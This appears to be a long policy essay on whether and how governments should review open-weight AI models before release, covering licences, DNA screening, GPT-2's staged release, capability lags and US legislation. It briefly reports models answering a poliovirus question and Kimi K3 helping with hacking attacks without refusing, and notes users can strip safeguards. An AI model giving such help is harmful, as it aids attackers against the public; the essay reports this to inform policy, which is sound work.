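To enforce a licence, a developer must find out that someone has broken it, identify them, and sue in a court with jurisdiction over them. Meta could not cut off the Chinese military researchers who allegedly ignored the ban on military use in its Llama licence. Even if it had won a case in the United States, it would have struggled to enforce the judgment against a foreign army. Özcan and colleagues conclude that what people can technically do with weights matters more than what a licence permits.

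A licence is easier to enforce against a company with assets and customers in a country where the developer can sue. It provides no control if the developer chose not to restrict use, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.2.

Governments can regulate business users directly, whatever the licence says. They could forbid banks or public contractors from using a particular model, and auditors would probably catch many violations. Such rules would affect a lot of activity. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handle roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. But most of that use is presumably harmless, and some of it is valuable, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. A ban on business use could have kept the model from Hugging Face but not from criminals.

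### Whom a ban would stop

MacCarthy thinks that governments should ban dangerous open-weight models. He argues that a ban would push them underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them as unattractive as stolen credit cards or illegal weapons. He quotes an objection from Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans while "bad actors abroad would simply download them." MacCarthy answers that people make the same objection to gun control, and that gun bans have nonetheless greatly improved public safety.

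One weakness of the comparison with guns is that seizing a gun leaves one fewer in circulation, while anyone can replace a deleted file from another copy. MacCarthy's other example, copyright infringement, is closer, since the law makes illegal copying less convenient without ending it. He also overstates his case when he writes that attackers would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service. Mixtral's release shows that attackers can get weights without such a platform, and anyone with enough hardware can run them without a cloud service.

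Peng's objection assumes that everyone who might misuse a model is determined to get it. That is roughly right for the worst biological attacks, but wrong for fake sexual images, which many people make with little skill or commitment. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model and a ban deters 950 of them. If each would have done similar harm, the ban prevents 95 per cent of the harm. But if only five of the 1,000 have the skill to make a virus, and all five are among the 50 who get the model anyway, the ban does almost nothing to reduce the risk of a pandemic.

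MacCarthy cites a test in which Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. A ban might well discourage someone who would simply type in that question, but such a person is among the least likely to succeed in a laboratory. MacCarthy accepts that companies and computers outside American jurisdiction are the real gap in enforcement, and hopes that cooperation with China can close it.

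### Screening DNA orders

Some protections work whichever AI model an attacker uses, if any. The main one is screening by companies that make DNA to order. They can compare each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is.

This screening has been voluntary for most of its history in the United States. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from government guidance in 2010 to President Biden's 2023 order, which made screening a condition of federal research funding. Executive Order 14292 overturned that policy in 2025. The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

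NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the replacement policy, which requires scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government previously relied on companies to vouch for their own screening software, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test it. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New synthesizers must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorized. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

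The policy does not cover buyers without federal funding. Suppliers that sell to both groups may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other criticisms that experts made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought the 50-unit minimum left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States, leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and does not address ways of altering DNA that need no synthesis. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027.

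A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would cover every buyer by having the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may also adopt American rules, even without a treaty, to keep selling to American customers.

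Screening also has to keep up with the models. The gap that Microsoft's researchers found took ten months to repair. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that future design tools could also evade existing safeguards, and therefore recommends combining several layers of defence.

### RAND's four layers

A RAND team led by Steph Guerra developed one such combination, meant to put obstacles along the whole path to an attack. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the plan has nine measures. They form four layers, and publishing a model's weights affects each layer differently.

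| Layer | Example | After a model's weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to information | Model safeguards, vetted access to sensitive data | Users can remove the safeguards, but controls on unpublished data still work |
| Limit access to materials | DNA screening | Still works, if the software recognizes new designs |
| Detect misuse early | Real-time monitoring | The developer sees nothing, so others must notice suspicious orders or activity |
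| Respond and identify the attacker | Rapid outbreak response, tracing the source | Still works |

The layers also stop different attackers. Guerra says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow down a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. The prospect that others would quickly detect an attack and trace it might deter a state, but someone acting alone may not care about being caught.

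Open weights weaken the layer of defense that is most useful against lone attackers, so defense depends more on DNA screening. But the new American screening policy applies to federally funded scientists, and a lone attacker is more likely to buy DNA privately. Extending screening to all customers would reduce the risk from open weights more than most controls on the weights themselves.

Detection also has weaknesses. In January 2026, police and the FBI raided an illegal laboratory in a house in Las Vegas. According to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on biological risk from open weights, its operator had also run a laboratory that officials discovered in Reedley, California, three years earlier. The authorities had known since 2023 of possible links to Las Vegas but found the second laboratory only after a separate tip. The essay does not claim that AI was involved,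 but the case suggests that monitoring can miss even a physical laboratory for years.

### How long a mistake lasts

If reviewers approve a model with a serious hazard they missed, and it causes harm at a steady rate, the total harm is proportional to how long it continues. The developer of a hosted model can end the harm by withdrawing the model once it discovers the problem, but harm from an open-weight model continues until there are adequate defences against it, for example when software companies have fixed the flaws that the model can exploit.

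Suppose the hazard causes $5 million of harm a month and somebody discovers it after two months. If the model is hosted, its developer withdraws it at once and the total harm is $10 million. If the weights are public and defences take 24 months from release to catch up, the total is $120 million. If hosting sites and cloud companies drop the open model as soon as the hazard is discovered, and this halves the monthly harm from then on, the total falls to $65 million. If defences are also ready six months after release, it falls to $20 million.

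A reviewer can use these totals to work out how sure to be before approving a model. If the total benefit of a release is $2 million, approval makes sense only when the chance of a missed hazard, multiplied by the harm it would do, is below $2 million. Dividing the benefit by the harm gives the highest chance of a missed hazard that the reviewer should accept.

| Release (all figures invented) | Months at $5 million | Months at $2.5 million | Total harm | Highest acceptable chance of a missed hazard |
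|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 2 | 0 | $10 million | 20% |
| Open weights, no later controls | 24 | 0 | $120 million | 1.7% |
| Open weights, dropped by sites and clouds | 2 | 22 | $65 million | 3.1% |
| Open weights, dropped, and defences ready early | 2 | 4 | $20 million | 10% |

On these numbers, a review of open weights with no later controls should be twelve times as strict as a review of the same model on a company's servers. Controls after publication nearly halve the harm, even though they don't recall any weights. Faster defences reduce it even more, so governments have a reason to pay for them whether or not they restrict any weights.

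The example assumes that the hazard causes the same harm each month in both forms. The monthly harm could be higher for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards and later tools may make the model more capable. Without logs, people might also take longer to discover the problem. But the benefits of open weights last as well, and nobody can take them away by order, the way Anthropic's customers lost theirs in June. If the open release were worth $10 million instead of $2 million, every acceptable chance in the open-release rows would be five times as high.

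The longer attackers can use a model that helps them start a pandemic, the more likely one becomes, even though a pandemic does not cause harm at a steady rate. If the model gives them a 0.1 per cent chance each month of starting one, the chance is about 0.2 per cent over two months and 2.4 per cent over 24. Withdrawing a hosted model would not stop a virus that was already spreading, so even hosted models need a strict review for this hazard.

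Reviewers should therefore estimate both how dangerous a model is and how long it would take to put defences in place. A software company may be able to fix a flaw within weeks, though customers often take longer to install the fix. Developing a new vaccine takes much longer. A model that is moderately useful for hacking could therefore reasonably pass a test that a model equally useful for biology would fail. Reviewers can also use the estimate to decide how long to delay a release. If the main danger were that a model could help someone order dangerous DNA, they might hold back the weights until suppliers screened all customers.

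Hosting a model for some months before publishing its weights lets the developer find mistakes at lower cost. In the example, a hazard that appears during the hosted period costs $10 million, while the same hazard found after publication could cost $120 million. But most users of the hosted version have its safeguards in place and cannot retrain it freely, so this period would reveal little about what people could do with altered weights. Testers would still have to look for those dangers before publication.

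## Whether holding back one model matters when others are published

Withholding a model's weights keeps its abilities from attackers only until somebody publishes another model that can do the same things. If that gap is three weeks, withholding mostly delays honest users, but three years may give defenders time to prepare. OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back the largest version of GPT-2 gave an early indication of how long the gap might last.

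### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model wrote coherent paragraphs of English, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and publish the work, but it hoped to limit how many organizations did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

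| 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Kept back the training data and training code |
| May | 355 million | Gave partners the two larger versions, and published sample text from all four |
| August | 774 million | Published a model agreement for sharing weights with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

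Four research partners studied the unreleased versions. Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's writing, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect its text after fine-tuning. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes long negotiations over the legal terms.

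OpenAI chose these partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly because testers may seem reluctant to criticize a company that can end their access.

Cornell's readers rated text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. But a developer who compares each version only with the one before can approve a series of small steps that add up to a large one. The Middlebury team had also shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse in nine months, but it admitted that it could not observe what governments or sophisticated criminals were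 doing.

### The students who copied it

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he would publish his version, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His copy was also much weaker than he had thought. In an *Addendum* to his account, he reported that it had an error score of 109 on one standard word-prediction test, compared with about 9 for GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but did not know all the details of how GPT-2 was trained. He still kept the weights private, partly because someone might use them as a shortcut to a better model.

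Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy of GPT-2. According to Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues in *OpenGPT-2*, the students had never worked on language models before. They adapted a similar model's code, collected web pages by following OpenAI's brief description, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing that Google provided. Their model did about as well as OpenAI's on most of the tests they ran. They argued that withholding GPT-2 offered little security because so many people could replicate it, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

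The students also published their training data, so anyone else trying to copy the model could skip collecting it. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023), the dataset attracted new interest during the chatbot boom.

OpenAI kept the full-size model out of public reach for about six months, although its release plan lasted nine. It lasted that long partly because other developers also held back. Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models, and Grover's developers, whose code the Brown students adapted, withheld their larger versions for a time. A developer who says that someone else would publish anyway may be underestimating how much others follow its example, although such restraint ends as soon as one group disagrees.

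A leak can end efforts to hold back a model even sooner. Solaiman notes that when Stability AI began a staged release of its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

### What people concluded about GPT-2

Many academics objected from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, and that some claimed the model was nothing special and OpenAI was looking for publicity. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI's staff thought the staged release and the partnerships were both worth repeating.

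OpenAI later changed its account, saying in a 2025 post on safety that it had been more cautious with GPT-2 than the model's apparent power warranted. It linked this caution to an old assumption that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left OpenAI, called this a rewriting of history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that no part of the plan depended on that assumption, and that many security experts had thanked the company. Brundage feared that the new account would make people demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before delaying any model.

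Jack Clark, another member of the original team and later at Anthropic, took a position between these two. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes his view that the harms people forecast from AI will generally happen, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. Clark therefore warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, particularly because governments rarely give up powers.

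Delaying the full GPT-2 model probably prevented little harm. The 774-million-parameter version wrote almost as convincingly, and OpenAI saw no serious misuse of it in the three months after its release. But OpenAI could not have known this in February 2019. It found out by publishing weaker versions first, which a developer can do only if those versions are harmless enough to release with no way to recall them.

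### How far open models trailed in 2026

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first scored as well as a given open-weight model on a set of tests. If the closed model came out four months earlier, the lag is four months.

In May 2026, the research organization Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, as measured by an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, found that the lag in hacking depended on the task. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short exercises, but nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has newer figures, including one for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight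 model on its hacking index.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show open models steadily closing the gap. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, so its estimate fell, but Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. The two organizations used different tests, which could explain the difference. Closed models improved sharply in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would improve as much.

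An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best one. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculated in June 2026 that GLM-5.2, with 51 points on a widely used index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model that June, Claude Fable 5, had 60 points.

### The gap between one open model and the next

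All these estimates compare open models with closed ones, so they suggest how long the public might wait for an equivalent if a leading American company kept its best weights private, as most do. A reviewer deciding whether to let an open-weight developer publish needs to know how soon another open-weight developer will release an equally capable model, and that wait can be much shorter.

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, and AISI judged it the best at hacking of the open-weight models it had tested. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. British and American government testers then found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking, though still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. It also helped with attacks without refusing. If a reviewer had stopped GLM-5.2 in June, the stronger Kimi K3 would still have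 been available about six weeks later. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August.

Epoch AI's index shows a similar pattern for general ability. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached 145.8 in July 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 when it came out on 1 December, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 eight weeks later. The margins of error are several points wide, so DeepSeek could have argued that an equivalent model was already public.

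A published model is an equivalent only if the same attackers can use it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China, and would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, so someone who could run a smaller model might be unable to run it. Price also matters. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. A new, cheaper open model may therefore add risk even if its abilities are not new, because attackers can afford to use it far more often.

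### Why specialized biological models may differ

These lags may not hold in biology, because a model can have strong general ability without knowing much about dangerous biology. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policymakers, points out that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their general ability but did barely better than chance on questions about biological threats. Two models could thus have the same score on Epoch AI's index and differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a virus.

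How long it takes others to copy a specialized tool depends mostly on whether they can get its training data. The Brown students could copy GPT-2 because its training text came from the public web. Anyone who wanted to copy Tern, the hypothetical gene-therapy model, could afford the computing power but would not have the company's measurements of how viruses escape the immune system. They would have to repeat months or years of laboratory work or persuade the company to share its results. Withholding Tern could therefore keep its abilities scarce for much longer than four months, even if only one country required a review.

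The lag could also be shorter than for a chatbot. If the important data are already public, a small team might train an equivalent cheaply. Evo's users needed only weeks to train it on viruses that its developers had left out of its training data. Reviewers should therefore ask what a rival would need to copy the model, and whether the rival already has it.

### What a delay is worth

In the earlier example, a published model caused $5 million of harm a month for the 24 months that defenders needed to catch up, or $120 million in all. If reviewers withhold the model, the harm begins only when someone publishes an equivalent.

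The harm the delay prevents depends on what defenders do in the meantime. If they work on defenses throughout, each month of delay removes a month of harm. If they start only once a dangerous model is public, attackers still get their full 24 months, only later. The table shows the harm prevented, using invented figures.

| Time until an equivalent appears | Defenders wait | Defenders work at half pace | Defenders work at full pace |
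|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | $0 | $3.75 million | $7.5 million |
| 6 months | $0 | $15 million | $30 million |
| 24 months | $0 | $60 million | $120 million |

If no defence is possible, the first column is too pessimistic, because each month the model is held back avoids a month of the harm it would cause.

Withholding a model also has costs. Suppose honest users lose $2 million in benefits for each month they wait, and the review costs $3 million. If defenders work at full pace, each month of delay prevents $5 million of harm, so the review is worthwhile when an equivalent model is more than a month away. At half pace, each month prevents only $2.5 million of harm, and the equivalent has to be more than six months away. At two-fifths of full pace or less, withholding is never worthwhile, because users lose at least as much as defenders gain. A six-week delay, like the one that stopping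 GLM-5.2 might have produced, would be worthwhile only if defenders worked at more than four-fifths of full pace.

Defenders have sometimes used lead time well but still needed more of it. Microsoft and its partners took ten months to improve DNA screening, so a four-month lead would have covered less than half of the work. In 2019, after nine months, OpenAI had a detector that recognized about 95 per cent of text from the full GPT-2, but the company considered that rate too low to rely on without other checks.

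Attackers may exploit a software flaw even after developers have published a fix, because the fix takes time to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### China's support for open release, and its doubts

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so how soon an equivalent to a withheld model appears depends heavily on decisions in China. The Chinese government has encouraged open release. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source." He also warned about the pace of AI, and The Wire China suggested that limits might now be necessary.

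Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese companies' most advanced models, but gives no details of what the controls would cover. If China stopped its best weights from leaving the country, an American decision to withhold a model would delay access to similar capabilities for longer, because the most likely substitutes would be unavailable.

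Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish some models and withhold others. Sharma describes Alibaba's open Qwen models as a way to attract customers to its cloud business, and notes that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Epoch AI lists other Alibaba models, including Qwen3-Max, as available only through an API. If a company earns more from hosting its models as they improve, it might stop publishing its best weights even without an order from Beijing.

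Open-weight models do not seem to have been prominent in talks between the US and Chinese governments. Hedlin wrote on 24 September 2026, at the start of President Trump's White House summit with Xi, that what to do about these models had attracted surprisingly little attention. The leaders may have discussed it after he wrote.

### Would leadership move elsewhere?

Opponents of review often argue that if one country holds back its models, users will turn to another country's. Hedlin thinks an American retreat from open weights would make the world less safe, since people would download Chinese models with weaker safeguards. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says there is a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. An American review that Chinese companies could ignore would not cover most of the strongest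 open-weight models.

That is a good argument against expecting much from an American review of general-purpose models on its own. It is a weaker argument about the effects of review, because China took the lead before any American agency had the power to refuse a release. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, five points below the Qwen model that Alibaba had published 11 days earlier. American companies had mostly chosen to keep their best weights private for their own reasons.

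Sharma's account also suggests that a short review would reduce American influence only slightly for now. She worries that countries will come to depend on Chinese models, chips and training programmes as they once did on Huawei's telephone networks. But she describes that dependence as still shallow, because a government using a Chinese model today could switch to an American one within months. A 90-day review would reduce American influence more if switching became expensive.

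Supporters of review reply that only a few developers produce the most capable open models. The models on Hedlin's list of leading models all come from four companies: Z.AI, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If all four agreed to have their riskiest models reviewed, nobody else could quickly replace what they withheld. The four are also in one country, so an agreement with a single government could cover them all.

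Getting that agreement would be difficult. Hedlin argues that if the United States had no comparable open models to restrict, China would suspect an American proposal of being an excuse to hold back Chinese industry. He therefore wants American companies to publish strong open models first, so that both sides would give something up. He also suggests that the United States share methods for making open weights safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Developers would also need to tell one another more about their plans. Solaiman and colleagues found in 2019 that they could seldom learn how far other groups had got in copying GPT-2, although the effect of their own decision depended on that progress.

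The advantage of having few developers will not last for any given level of ability. In 2019, OpenAI thought it should withhold the full GPT-2, but by 2024, according to Willison, much larger models were openly available. Four companies might be able to keep a dangerous ability private this year, but as costs fall, many more developers will be able to reproduce it, including some who never joined the agreement.

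## Who has the authority to require a review

An agreement among the leading open-weight developers would need someone to enforce it. In biology, funding agencies usually do this, but they have no power over companies like Moonshot and Meta. A government that wanted to examine these companies' weights before release would need another source of authority.

The government could instead attach a review requirement to another benefit that developers want, such as computing power. In November 2026 two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, asked the Trump administration to give American open-weight developers more access to it, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. An agency that lent developers computers could require a review of any model trained on them. That might suit universities and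 small companies like the makers of Tern, the hypothetical gene-therapy model. But a company with its own data centres could decline, and the offer would not extend to Chinese companies.

Governments can also use their purchasing power. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the White House has discussed a milder measure, which would make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites. This would cover companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Both measures would put pressure on users after a model is published, and neither would make its developer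 submit anything beforehand. Agencies could go further and buy only software built on reviewed models, which would give developers a commercial reason to submit their models for review.

A developer that wants nothing from the state will submit to review only if a law requires it, whoever paid for the model.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

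Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those other partners, although press accounts often describe them as coming before public release. This sequence suits a hosted model, which a company can offer to officials in June, to banks and power companies in July and to everyone in August, stopping at any point. An open-weight developer could follow the same schedule if it hosted the model first. The order does not mention open weights. Its threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

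Section 3(c) of the order bars reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But Congress could still pass a licensing law, and officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Ten days after the President signed the order, the government used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two best models.

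Officials also have informal influence. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed Sam Altman to get other agencies' agreement first, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". That description seems fair for an American company that has just seen the government shut down a rival's products, but the same pressure would have little effect on a developer in Beijing.

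### The August framework and open models

Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August but did not publish it. Axios reported in *Scoop*, citing people briefed on the framework, that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either quality. It excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release.

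During the 30 days, the company must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves almost no time to ask for changes in training.

Excluding open models is hard to defend on safety grounds, because mistakes about closed models are easier to correct. Within days there were reports that the exclusion might not last. *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a Russian account of a *Wired* story of 12 August, reports that the White House plans to include open models once they match systems such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described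 the same preparations a day later. *Wired* expected the change within months.

No such change had become public by late November. On 24 November, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the administration had told developers over the summer it would not put open-weight models through the tests. A White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was still "strong support" for such models. The two accounts are compatible if officials meant to exempt the open models of 2026 and include stronger ones later. Outsiders cannot check this because the framework is unpublished. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unresolved question.

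The government and the companies also do not have to publish the reviews or reveal who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". A hospital choosing between two models would not learn from the programme whether either had passed.

### The federal testing centre

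The government's civilian experts on AI testing work at a small centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It now has a third name, CAISSI, which refers to superintelligence. Congress never formally authorized the centre, so an administration can reshape it at will.

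América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish, gives the US centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The US centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

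Critics fear that the White House could now soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the President might bring it money and attention. The centre could not currently do the work that supporters of review want, which includes altering each model as a well-funded attacker would. The *Great American AI Act*, a bipartisan draft bill from June, would have authorized the centre by law and given it $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times its present budget, but the centre's job under the draft was to evaluate systems and write voluntary standards, with no power to refuse a release.

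### Bills that would make review compulsory

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November, comes closest to pre-publication review. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would check whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this and could take another 30. As MeriTalk describes the bill, a developer could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

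Like the automatic approval described earlier for Tern, that last rule could let dangerous weights through by default if the agency is overworked. The bill would also require a new review after substantial modifications. A company that hosts a model could comply, but the thousands of people who fine-tune a downloaded one could not realistically all submit their versions to the NSA for review.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was written with hosted models in mind. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, and would require companies to keep the ability to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if the computing for its training cost more than $100 million and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500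 million from it in the previous year. The bill would not cover a newly published free model, which has earned nothing. If it did, the developer could keep the ability to shut the model down only by never publishing the weights.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act in the House focuses on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Its sponsors have disagreed about whether it should override stricter state laws.

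Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats could pass a compulsory review in the House without Republican votes, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

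### Export law and published weights

Export control already gives American officials power over private companies, without a grant or a new statute. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. But the exclusion for biologists' published results also covers unclassified software that the public can get and is free to pass on. Posting a file on an open website is enough to qualify. Even if model weights were on the control list, a company might therefore need a licence to send them to a laboratory in Canada but not to publish them online.

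In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list for the first time. The rule covered the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, and exempted open-weight models. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Commerce Department's reasoning that the benefits of publishing open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The word "currently" left room to change the exemption later. The Trump administration began withdrawing the whole rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

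The exclusion for published material is a regulation, and officials have made exceptions to it. They still control some published encryption software, and since 2020 they have also controlled certain files for making guns when posted online in a form that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly. The gun exception is the better precedent for weights, because it distinguishes a description of a gun from a file that a machine can use to make one. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for weights that exceed some threshold of danger. That exception would bind only American developers and would almost certainly be challenged in court.

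A hosted model raises a different problem, because its weights never leave the server. If only the weights count as an export, a customer in Paris who types a question receives no export, but the answer might itself contain controlled information. Just Security, a legal website, gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. On this view, the developer may be exporting technology with each such answer. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, which may be why the order to Anthropic covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

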